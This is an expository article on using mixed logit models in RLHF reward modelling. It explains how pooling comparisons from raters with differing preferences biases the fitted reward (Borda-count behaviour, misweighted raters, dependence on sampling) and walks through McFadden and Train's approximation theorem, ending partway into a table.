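# Mixed logit models for raters with different preferences in reward modelling

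## What are reward models, and what is a mixed logit?

A reward model is a function that scores an answer to a prompt. To build one, developers of large language models have people, called raters, read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers fit the function so that its scores predict the raters' choices, then train the language model to write answers that score well. A mixed logit is a model of choice from economics in which people give different weights to the features of their options, and those weights follow a probability distribution across the population.

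Nearly every reward model uses the ordinary logit, the formula that the mixed logit extends. The economist Daniel McFadden used it to forecast demand for the San Francisco area's BART trains before the system existed. The ordinary logit in its usual form gives everyone the same tastes. The mixed logit lets tastes differ from person to person, but most work on reward modelling still treats them as the same.

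### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer. Comparisons are useful because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone have no single correct version to copy. Finally, developers train the language model, now called the "policy", to get a high reward.

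That last stage needs a brake. The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases its score without limit ends up with answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model of the first stage. The objective is to maximise

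E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises it has a simple form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With λ = 1/2, raising an answer's reward by one unit multiplies its odds against any other answer by e², about 7.4. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. Developers instead approach the optimum gradually by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

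Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the same formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ · log Z(x).

The normalizing term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can then replace the rewards with log ratios of policies and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling loop.

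In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) checks the inversion on a toy problem about keeping or replacing an engine. The recovered rewards are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage, but the difference between keeping and replacing is exactly right in both cases. Rawat also points out that DPO does not address whose preferences count. The policy still contains the reward and every assumption about raters in the comparison formula.

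### Why the comparison formula is a logit

Economists derive choice probabilities from what they call random utility. A rater's utility for an answer is its reward plus a random disturbance, which covers whatever the reward leaves out:

U_A = r_A + ε_A and U_B = r_B + ε_B.

The rater picks A when U_A exceeds U_B. Suppose the disturbances are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below t is exp(−exp(−t)). Write Δ for the reward difference r_A − r_B. Answer A wins when ε_B falls below ε_A + Δ. Fixing ε_A at t, finding that chance and then averaging over t gives

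P(A beats B) = ∫ exp(−exp(−t−Δ)) · exp(−t) · exp(−exp(−t)) dt.

The substitution s = exp(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−s · (1 + exp(−Δ))) from zero to infinity, and so

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model: one answer beats another with probability equal to the logistic function of their reward difference. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. An equivalent way to write it is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), which is the economists' logit for a choice between two options. Rawat says outright that the reward-model formula is a binary logit, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, reach it by the same random-utility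 route. Only the vocabulary differs. "Utility" in choice models is "reward" in reinforcement learning, as Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, tells students.

Only Δ enters the formula, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the choice probabilities. We also can't determine the size of the noise from these probabilities. If the disturbances were q times as large, the probability would be σ(Δ/q), and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states explicitly that multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. The usual convention sets the noise scale to one. The model then represents a rater who picks the higher-reward answer very consistently as having large reward differences, which we call a high preference strength.

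### Rewards as weighted sums

A developer wants scores for answers that no rater has seen, so the reward has to depend on features of the answer. The simplest version is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = φ(x, y) · β,

in which φ is a list of features and β a list of weights. For a language model, φ is typically the last hidden layer, the numbers the network computes just before it predicts the next word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard construction: take a pretrained model, remove the part that predicts words and attach a linear map from that layer to a single number. The list is long. Liu and colleagues give 768 entries for the small GPT-2 and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. It also limits what the reward can express, because two answers with identical features must get identical scores, a point that Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability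 Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, build on. With φ held fixed, fitting β is plain logistic regression on the difference in features between the two answers.

Suppose we describe each answer by two features, brevity and caution. Someone asks whether two common painkillers are safe to take together. Answer A is one line long and has no warnings, so it scores 1 on brevity and 0 on caution. Answer B is long and careful, so it scores 0 on brevity and 1 on caution. Three raters, Ines, Tom and Wei, weigh these features differently.

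| Rater | Weight on brevity | Weight on caution | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Tom | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Wei | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2% |

Each row is an ordinary logit. Ines and Tom lean towards the short answer, and Wei almost never picks it.

### Letting the weights vary

Standard practice ignores the rows and fits one β to all the comparisons. This gives a pooled model, which has a single Bradley–Terry reward for everyone. Koyejo says most machine-learning applications pool this way.

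A mixed logit treats β as a random coefficient instead: each rater has their own weights, and the analyst regards them as a draw from a mixing distribution G. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) starts from a similar picture, with each rater a random draw from a target population. For a single comparison by a rater about whom the analyst knows nothing else, the probability is the logit averaged over G:

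P(A beats B) = ∫ σ(β · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)]) dG(β).

*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) gives this formula for any number of options. In the example, G puts a third of its weight on each rater, so the integral is the mean of the last column, 54%.

If we average the weights first, we get 4/3 on brevity and 5/3 on caution, which puts B ahead by a third of a unit and gives A only a 42% chance of being chosen. Averaging the raters' choice probabilities instead puts A ahead. The pooled model is biased because these two ways of averaging give different results.

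An analyst might, for example, assume that the mixing distribution G is normal and estimate its mean and covariances, or assume a finite number of rater types, each with its own β. Economists call the finite version a latent class model. McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit with suitable features and a suitable G can approximate any choice model based on utility maximisation as closely as desired.

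The model predates that theorem and first appeared in 1980, in two studies of demand for cars. Train (2012) explains in *Mixed Logit* that cars came first because those studies used market shares rather than individual purchases, so the researchers had to compute a slow integral only once for the whole market. Early studies of individual customers used only one or two random coefficients, and larger models became practical with faster computers and better simulation methods. Train credits the mixed logit with lifting three restrictions of the ordinary logit. It allows tastes to vary, does not restrict how people switch between options, and lets unobserved influences on one person's choices persist over time. Switching patterns matter mainly when there are three or more options, but the persistence of a person's tastes is very useful for pairwise comparisons.

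### One comparison or several from the same rater

Suppose each rater judges a second pair of answers, to a different prompt, and again one answer is short and the other cautious. A rater brings the same weights to both comparisons. McFadden and Train's formula for a sequence of choices therefore multiplies the logits first, while β is held fixed, and averages afterwards:

P(all T choices) = ∫ ∏ₜ σ(β · dₜ) dG(β),

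where dₜ is the feature vector of the answer chosen in comparison t minus that of the answer rejected.

In the example, the chance that one rater picks the short answer in both of two comparisons is the mean of 0.88², 0.73² and 0.02², or about 44%. If two independently drawn raters each labelled one comparison, the chance that both picked the short answer would be 0.54², or about 30%. A single rater makes the same kind of choice twice, whether short or cautious, 79% of the time, while two independent raters match 50% of the time.

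An analyst can see that gap only by knowing which labels came from the same rater. Linked data, which economists call panel data, include this information. Without it, anonymous data in this example would show only a 54% win rate for short answers, and three identical, nearly indifferent raters would produce the same figure. Which of the two formulas an analyst can use therefore depends on whether the dataset keeps rater identifiers. Liu and colleagues single out PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models, as a dataset in which variation between users is a signal worth studying.

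The sequence formula assumes that a rater's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. This is a simplification, because the same person may judge carefully on one kind of question and carelessly on another. Some of the work that Liu and colleagues survey allows for this variation.

### Four meanings of "tractable"

"Tractable" can mean that a model takes little compute, can be optimised reliably, can be learned from realistic data, or works with existing training pipelines. A model can have some of these properties without the others. The ordinary logit does well on all four, which must explain much of its popularity.

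The probability takes little compute to calculate because it has a closed form. The network scores each answer in one pass, and the probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

The log likelihood is reliable to optimise, at least when the reward is linear in β. Each comparison contributes log σ(β · d), where d is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected one's. The second derivative of that term is −σ(1 − σ) times the matrix d dᵀ, which cannot be positive in any direction. The log likelihood is therefore concave, so every local maximum is a global one, a result that Bierlaire credits to McFadden's 1974 work. Developers usually train the whole network along with β, however, and the guarantee no longer applies because the reward is not linear in all the fitted parameters. Even in the linear case, the maximum may lie at infinity. For example, when each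 item has its own score, the estimate for an item that wins every comparison grows without bound. For this version, Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 condition that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Adding a small penalty on large scores removes the problem.

The ordinary logit's data requirements are also well studied. Its rewards are identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine them uniquely, once the additive constant and the noise scale are fixed, provided the comparisons connect all the items. For items paired at random, Fang and colleagues report that the estimates converge for every item at once when each of n items is compared with only on the order of log n others. With somewhat denser comparisons, the errors are approximately normal, so one can compute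 confidence intervals. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that maximum likelihood converges when rewards are linear in features. It also shows that a policy trained on the resulting reward can still fail, and that a deliberately pessimistic estimate does better if the data cover the relevant answers.

The reward model is trained with one loss function, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and outputs one number per answer, which PPO uses as the reward. DPO uses the same loss with log ratios in place of rewards. Neither method uses the rater's identity.

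A mixing distribution puts an integral inside the logarithm, usually one without a closed form, and the log likelihood is generally no longer concave. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of Bradley–Terry models as "notoriously difficult to analyze", partly because different mixtures can imply the same win rates. The fitted model also contains a distribution of rewards for each answer, while PPO requires a single number. Faster hardware speeds up computing the integral, but it cannot help an analyst choose between two mixing distributions that fit the comparisons equally well.

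## What goes wrong when one reward function is fitted to raters who disagree?

When raters have different preferences, their pooled comparisons follow an average of several Bradley–Terry formulas. That average is generally not a Bradley–Terry model, so a single reward function generally cannot reproduce the win rates. Even when it can, the reward may differ from the average utility that raters assign to an answer, and sometimes the two rank a pair of answers in opposite orders.

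### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not a Bradley–Terry model

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference between their rewards. If we go around any three answers and come back to the start, these differences cancel:

log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C) + log-odds(C beats A) = 0.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent condition to prove that a mixture can break the rule. One of their examples has two equally common rater types. One type assigns three answers rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other assigns them 1, 2 and 4, so they agree on the order and differ only in how much they like the third answer. Averaging their choice probabilities gives log-odds of 1 for the second answer over the first and 1.424 for the third over the second. Under a Bradley–Terry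 model, the log-odds for the third over the first would be the sum of these, 2.424, but the mixture gives 2.398. The difference is small, but it means that no single reward function can fit all three comparisons exactly.

The gap can be much larger when raters disagree about the order. Suppose three raters with firm preferences rank three answers in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Each win rate is about 2/3, so the three log-odds sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08. The best single reward gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More comparisons would measure the win rates more precisely, but the fitted reward would still score the answers equally.

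Statisticians call such a model misspecified because no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. As the data grow, maximum likelihood still converges to the reward whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs the developer chose to compare.

### What better features can repair

A natural response is to use a larger network with richer features. Dong and colleagues work out how far this helps. They start from the excess loss, the amount by which a reward's log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every pooled win rate, and show that it splits exactly into two parts:

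excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss is the information lost when different answers have identical features. The agreement cost is the remaining loss, which arises because no scalar score can match the win rates, even when answers with identical features are treated as the same answer.

Their example uses the cycle above, with features (1, 0) for X, (0, 1) for Y and (1, 1) for Z. A reward that uses only the first feature gives X and Z the same score, although Z beats X two times in three. The excess loss is then all embedding loss. A reward that uses both features can give all three answers different scores, so the embedding loss is zero and the excess is all agreement cost. The total excess is the same in both cases because the best reward is still a three-way tie, which adds about 0.057 to the log loss for each comparison of two different answers.

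Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss. One term falls as the features become finer, and the other depends on how often three randomly chosen answers form a clear cycle. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. DPO followed the same pattern. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

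Disagreement alone cannot explain that last result. A developer who adds features and keeps the old ones can still fit the old reward function, so the lowest achievable loss on the whole population cannot rise. A rise in the measured total must have another cause, such as a fit that stopped short of the optimum or a limit on the size of reward differences like the one the theorem imposes. The split does show that richer features do not remove the agreement cost. Training the features and the reward together does not reliably help either. In Dong and colleagues' model of repeated training, each round shifts the sampled answers towards high rewards. The process does not guarantee that either part shrinks, and it settles only when the reward is constant on the data.

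### A perfect fit with the wrong sign

With only two answers there is no misfit at all, because one reward difference can match any win rate. The reward can still be badly wrong, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show with two rater types. Take an answer that 70% of raters value at 1 and 30% value at −5, against an alternative that everyone values at 0. Its average utility is

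0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8.

Its chance of winning a comparison with a random rater is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−5) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 ≈ 0.514.

The pooled model therefore gives the answer a reward of log(0.514/0.486), or about +0.055. It reproduces the win rate exactly, so no check of its fit would reveal a problem. If the developer trains a policy with λ = 1/2, the pooled reward raises the odds of the policy giving this answer rather than the alternative by about 12%, whereas using average utility as the reward would cut those odds by 80%.

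The error has no upper limit. If the minority lost 50 instead of 5, average utility would fall to −14.3, but the win rate would only fall from 51.4% to 51.2%, because a rater who loses 5 already rejects the answer 99.3% of the time. With a loss of 5, average utility is negative while the win rate is above 50% whenever the majority makes up between about 68% and 83% of raters, so the example doesn't depend on a finely chosen split.

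The objection to favouring the answer that 70% of raters prefer assumes that average utility is the right target and that utilities are comparable between people. Someone who thinks the majority should decide may therefore see nothing wrong with favouring it. Comparability is a strong assumption because choices do not reveal the size of the noise. A careful rater with mild feelings can look the same as a careless one with strong feelings.

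### Consistent raters get less weight

Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for this effect when rewards are linear in features. Let x be the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, and suppose x is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ. The pooled estimate b maximises the expected log likelihood. Setting the derivative to zero gives

E_x[σ(x · b) x] = E_x[E_β[σ(x · β)] x].

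The left side contains the pooled model's choice probabilities and the right side contains the population's. A result called Stein's lemma states that, for normal x and a smooth function f, E[f(x) x] equals Σ times the average gradient of f. The gradient of σ(x · β) is σ′(x · β) β. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling Σ leaves

E_x[σ′(x · b)] b = E_β[w(β) β], where w(β) = E_x[σ′(x · β)].

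The factor in front of b is positive, so b points in the same direction as a weighted mean of the raters' coefficients. The slope σ′ equals σ(1 − σ), the variance of a choice made with probability σ, so each rater's weight is the average variance of that rater's choices. Raters whose choices vary more therefore get larger weights than raters who nearly always choose the same way.

We can see the effect with Ines, Tom and Wei, the three raters who weighed brevity against caution. Suppose the feature differences in the training pairs are independent standard normal draws.

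| Rater | Weights on brevity and caution | Choice variance w | Pull on the estimate (w × length of β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | (2, 0) | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| Tom | (2, 1) | 0.141 | 0.32 |
| Wei | (0, 4) | 0.091 | 0.36 |

The plain mean of their coefficients, (1.33, 1.67), favours the cautious answer, as before. The pooled estimate is about (1.08, 0.93), which puts the short answer ahead by 0.15. Wei cares most about caution, but each unit of Wei's coefficients counts only 60% as much as a unit of Ines's.

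Under the normal assumption that Aouad and colleagues make, the pull w(β)β of extremely decided raters levels off at 1/√(2π), about 0.40, because w falls in inverse proportion to the length of β when coefficients are large. Their stronger claim, that this pull shrinks to zero and the pooled model ignores such raters, is therefore wrong. If Wei's weight on caution doubled to 8, Wei's effect on the plain mean would double, but the pull in the table would rise only from 0.36 to 0.39. The pooled model still reflects which way very decided raters lean, but takes almost no account of how strongly they feel. Similarly, in the two-type example, the 30% who dislike the answer still count against it, but making their loss larger barely changes the result.

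### When the pooled estimate still points the right way

The weighting does not bias the direction of the estimate if the distortions cancel. Aouad and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this (Proposition 4) when features are isotropic, meaning independent with equal variances. Each rater's deviation from the mean coefficients has a part parallel to the mean and a part perpendicular to it. The condition is that, among raters with the same parallel part, the perpendicular part is symmetric around zero. With such features, a rater's weight depends only on the length of their coefficient vector β. Two raters with the same parallel part and opposite perpendicular parts have coefficient vectors of equal length, so they get equal weights and their perpendicular parts cancel.

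This argument places the estimate on the line through the mean, but the estimate can still point in the opposite direction from the mean. The proof assumes that the component along the mean is positive, and the two-type example shows that it can be negative. Suppose there is one feature, 70% of raters give it a weight of 1 and 30% a weight of −5, and the feature differences are standard normal. With only one feature, there is no component perpendicular to the mean, so the condition holds. The weighted mean is 0.7 × 0.207 − 0.3 × 0.376, or about +0.03, while the true mean is −0.8. The proposition needs a further assumption, such as tastes that are symmetric around the mean in every direction.

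Normally distributed coefficients have that symmetry, so only the sideways condition matters. It holds when the part along the mean and the sideways part are uncorrelated. This happens exactly when the mean is an eigenvector of the coefficients' covariance matrix, meaning that multiplying the mean by the matrix only rescales it.

A diagonal covariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for the pooled estimate to point in the same direction as the mean, so Aouad and colleagues are too loose when they write that the covariance essentially has to be diagonal. If the mean is (1, 1), multiplying it by a diagonal covariance with variances 1 and 4 gives (1, 4), so the pooled estimate points in a different direction. Multiplying it by a covariance with variances of 2 and a correlation of one half gives (3, 3), so the pooled estimate points in the same direction.

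The pooled estimate can point away from the raters' mean coefficients even when raters are distributed symmetrically around that mean. In one counterexample, half the raters have coefficients (2, −1) and the other half (0, 1), so the mean is (1, 0) and the second feature should not count. The raters with (0, 1) have a shorter coefficient vector and get more weight, so the pooled estimate rewards the second feature and points about 13 degrees away from the mean.

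We have no obvious reason to expect real preferences to meet the eigenvector condition. It fails, for instance, if people who feel strongly in general also care unusually strongly about caution. When features are not isotropic, the condition also depends on the covariance of the feature differences, so a developer can break it just by changing which answers raters compare.

Aouad and colleagues also measured the error in a simulation. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to act as 200 personas built from long interviews with real people, and collected the personas' preferences over 43,834 pairs of answers. They then fitted a separate coefficient vector to each persona and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the pooled estimate was 63 degrees away from that average and ranked about 12% of the pairs differently. When they exaggerated the differences between personas,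 raising the coefficient of variation from 0.59 to 2.05, the angle grew to 74 degrees and the share of pairs ranked differently rose to 18%.

The angle overstates the error. If feature differences were equally likely to point in any direction, an angle of 63 degrees would reverse about 35% of pairs. The actual share is lower, which suggests that the answers differ mostly along directions on which the two vectors agree. Some of the angle may also be estimation error, because 2,880 coefficients were estimated from 200,000 comparisons.

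### The pooled reward follows the Borda count

When the reward can give each answer its own score, there is a more general description of what the pooled model learns. At the optimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate:

E_y′[σ(r(y) − r(y′))] = E_y′[P(y beats y′)].

Here y′ is an opponent drawn from the answers the developer samples for that prompt. The right side is the normalised Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers y to a random opponent. The left side increases with r(y), so the pooled reward ranks answers by Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) established this result for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Shirali and colleagues restate it for DPO. If all raters share the same reward function, ranking answers by Borda count is the same as ranking them by that reward.

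Average utility is the mean of the raters' utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that the Borda count differs because it first replaces each utility with its position in that rater's own distribution of utilities, then averages the positions. When the utilities are roughly normal, this transformation is an S-shaped curve that flattens extreme values. In their example, a minority of students care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students in the United States, and preference learning gives these students' interest too little weight.

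The Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common rater types judge summaries of different lengths. The last column gives the pooled reward calculated from the example's numbers, with the short summary's reward set to zero.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average utility | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
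| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.013 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The pooled reward ranks the medium summary first, even though it has the lowest average utility. Two of the three rater types mildly prefer it to the long summary, and two mildly prefer it to the short one. It therefore wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each, which puts it slightly ahead of both. With λ = 1/2 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on average utility would write short and long summaries each about twice as often as medium ones, while a policy trained on the pooled reward would write all three about equally often.

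Shirali and colleagues tested a similar set of preferences on a real language model, Llama-3-8B. They simulated three rater types who preferred long, short and mid-length texts, and used them to relabel 160,800 comparisons. A pooled reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a policy trained with ordinary DPO agreed on 67.4%. Training on comparisons where all three types agreed raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. In this setting, ignoring the types lowered agreement by about four percentage points, and most of DPO's error had other causes.

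### The ranking depends on which answers developers sample

An answer's Borda count depends on its opponents, so the pooled ranking can change when the developer samples different answers, even with unlimited data and no change in any rater's preferences. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally common types of rater. Type A gives three answers the rewards 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5, against 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. It also beats the first in 50.2% of comparisons. But the first beats the third in 57% of comparisons, while the second beats the third in only 52%. If the third answer makes up 2% of the sample and the other two are equally common, the second answer ranks highest, but at 4% the first answer does.

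The amount of noise in raters' choices can also change how the answers are ranked. With all three answers sampled equally often, doubling the noise in the same example reverses the order of the first two answers again, although average utility does not change.

Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys in the United States to see how often sampling could matter for real opinions. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for every answer option from how often the group chose it. They then searched for the smallest change from uniform sampling that would alter the Borda ranking while keeping every option in the sample. Such a change existed for 306 questions (20%), and it changed the top answer for 136 of them. In half of these cases, it was enough to move less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options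 to others (a total variation distance from uniform sampling of under 0.23).

For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, the Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each political group ranked it second or third. Average reward put "not at all likely" first. A shift of 0.2 in total variation was enough to change the Borda winner.

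The 20% figure includes every question for which some change in sampling could overturn the ranking. A change chosen at random would overturn fewer. The analysis also assumes that all members of a political group share one reward function, so it treats disagreement within a group as noise. Under uniform sampling, the Borda and average-reward rankings agreed on most questions. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the groups often gave similar answers, in which case a single reward function would have worked well enough.

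## What did McFadden and Train prove?

McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate utility maximisers when the analyst is free to choose both the features and the mixing distribution. Their theorem therefore shows that random coefficients can correct the poor fit of a pooled reward, but not that a particular set of features, such as the last layer of a language model, is rich enough to do so.

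### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The 1980 car studies that introduced the mixed logit addressed policy questions. Boyd and Mellman studied the effect of fuel economy standards on the American market, and Cardell and Dunbar studied the social effects of smaller cars. Both questions depend on which cars buyers switch to when the available cars change. The ordinary logit restricts this switching because it assumes that the ratio of the probabilities of any two options doesn't depend on what other options are available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, give the example of a new electric car the size of a subcompact. Among similar households, a logit predicts that the new car will take the same proportion of buyers from large luxury cars as from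 small ones, although buyers of small cars would probably switch more readily.

An analyst who drops IIA must also drop the ordinary logit. In *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2023) cite Luce's 1959 result that any choices satisfying IIA fit a logit for some set of utilities. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also traces the comparison formula in reward modelling to Luce's work.

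We can see what mixing changes by giving Ines, Tom and Wei a third answer, C. It is short and has no warnings, so it has the same two feature scores as A.

| | A, from A and B | B, from A and B | A, from all three | B, from all three | C, from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 88% | 12% | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| Tom | 73% | 27% | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Wei | 2% | 98% | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Average of the three | 54% | 46% | 30% | 39% | 30% |
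| One logit fitted to the 54–46 split | 54% | 46% | 35% | 30% | 35% |

With or without C, Ines picks A about 7.4 times as often as B, and Wei picks B about 55 times as often as A, so each rater obeys IIA. The average over raters does not, because C mostly attracts people who already liked short answers. The cautious answer therefore keeps 39% of the choices, compared with 30% under a single logit. Mixing doesn't change the model of each individual, though, so Ines still picks B only half as often once C appears, even though C offers nothing new.

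Raters who compare two answers at a time never face a third option, and *RLHF and IIA* (2023) acknowledges that the IIA flaw is not pronounced in ordinary pairwise training. But IIA still implies that, for any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A sum to zero. A mixture can break this rule.

Social choice theorists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different property from Luce's, that adding an option should not reverse the collective ranking of two others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that standard RLHF violates it. The pooled model's formula still has Luce's property, but its fitted ranking follows the Borda count and so depends on which other answers the developer samples.

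### What the theorem states

McFadden and Train let a person's utility depend on the observed attributes of an option, the observed characteristics of the person, and unobserved parts of both. They assume that:

- the observed attributes and characteristics lie in compact sets, which for lists of numbers means closed and bounded ones;
- utility is bounded and continuous, and the unobserved parts vary continuously with the observed ones;
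- two options tie with probability zero;
- the number of options in a choice set has an upper limit, and no two options share all their observed attributes.

For any tolerance, say one percentage point, the theorem guarantees a finite list of features and a mixing distribution for which the mixed logit's probabilities are within that tolerance of the true ones, for every choice set and every kind of person at once. The result extends to several choices by the same person if we treat each combination of choices as one option.

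These conditions are mild for raters. Answers of limited length form a finite set, which is always compact. The theorem excludes raters with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and raters whose tastes change with the answers they see. McFadden and Train postulate that people have their tastes before anyone offers them options.

An older result, the "mother logit" theorem, covers even more choice models without any mixing. It lets the utility of one option depend on the attributes of the others. Brownstone and Train object that the resulting model is no longer one of utility maximisation. A network that takes two answers together and predicts the winner is similar, because it can match any win rates but doesn't score an answer on its own. A mixed logit still assigns each answer a score for each rater.

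### How the proof works

The proof replaces the true utility with a polynomial, adds a little Gumbel noise and reads the random coefficients off the polynomial.

Because ties have probability zero, the utilities of two options nearly always differ by at least some small gap. By continuity and compactness, the same gap, 3/k, works for every pair of options if k is large enough. By a theorem of Weierstrass, some polynomial is within 1/k of the utility everywhere. Replacing the utility with this polynomial changes each option's value by at most 1/k, so the two options keep their order and still differ by at least 1/k.

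The next step is to add independent Gumbel draws divided by k². Two options switch rank only if one's draw exceeds the other's by more than k, which happens with probability 1/(1 + eᵏ). For k = 10, that is less than one in 20,000. Because the number of options is bounded, a large enough k makes the chance that the final choice changes as small as the analyst wants.

Every term of the polynomial is an observed quantity times an unobserved one. The observed quantities become the features, and the unobserved ones become the random coefficients. Multiplying everything by k² restores the noise to its standard size, so choices follow an ordinary logit once we fix the coefficients. Averaging over the coefficients then gives a mixed logit.

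Take raters who each have an ideal length u for an answer and lose utility with the square of the distance from it. An answer of length ℓ is worth

−(ℓ − u)² = 2uℓ − ℓ² − u².

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels, leaving the features ℓ and ℓ² with coefficients 2uk² and −k². The proof produced the squared length because the raters' utility depends on it. McFadden and Train add that an analyst may replace polynomials with other building blocks, such as Fourier series, wavelets and neural nets.

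### What the theorem leaves open

McFadden and Train acknowledge that the theorem gives no practical guide to choosing a simple mixing family or the number of terms. They find it somewhat reassuring that in simulation studies, a few random factors or latent classes captured quite complex patterns of taste. Those studies are evidence about the populations they simulated, but they don't set a general bound on the number of terms needed.

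They also warn that the data may not identify the parameters, and that estimates may grow without limit. The second problem can arise with the three raters whose rankings formed a Condorcet cycle. If each answer has its own indicator feature, each rater can have coefficients of 3c, 2c and c on their best, middle and worst answers. The mixture then puts all three win rates around the cycle at 66.2% when c = 5 and 66.66% when c = 10. If the raters never make a mistake, the true rate is exactly two thirds, so a larger c always fits better. McFadden and Train think this rarely matters in practice, because a real model always leaves something out and the noise term accounts for it.

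### A test for mixing, and an application to cars

Fitting a mixed logit requires simulation, so McFadden and Train devised a test that needs only an ordinary logit. The analyst fits the logit and, for each choice set, computes a feature's average across the options, weighted by their predicted choice probabilities. The analyst then creates an artificial variable equal to half the squared difference between each option's feature value and that average. If adding this variable to the logit significantly improves the fit, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that everyone has the same coefficient on the feature.

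For two answers this takes a simple form. Let d be the difference in the feature and p the predicted chance that the first answer wins. The artificial variable then adds a multiple of

½ · d² · (1 − 2p)

to the log-odds, and for small amounts of mixing the multiple is the variance of the coefficient. The test therefore looks for win rates that are closer to 50% than the logit predicts, especially where the answers differ a lot. When p is one half the term vanishes, so an even split between raters with opposite tastes can escape it entirely.

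The test also often fails to detect differences in preferences in McFadden and Train's own simulations, which used 1,000 choices among three options. In one, half the people had a coefficient of −0.5 and half had 1.5, and the test detected the difference at the 5% level in only 8.2% of runs. In another, half the people cared only about one feature and half only about the other, and the test detected the difference in 39.8% of runs. McFadden and Train advise analysts to use a lenient significance level and to allow too much variation rather than too little.

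Their application uses a survey in which 4,654 Californians each chose among six hypothetical vehicles that differed in fuel, size, price and other attributes.

| Model | Log likelihood |
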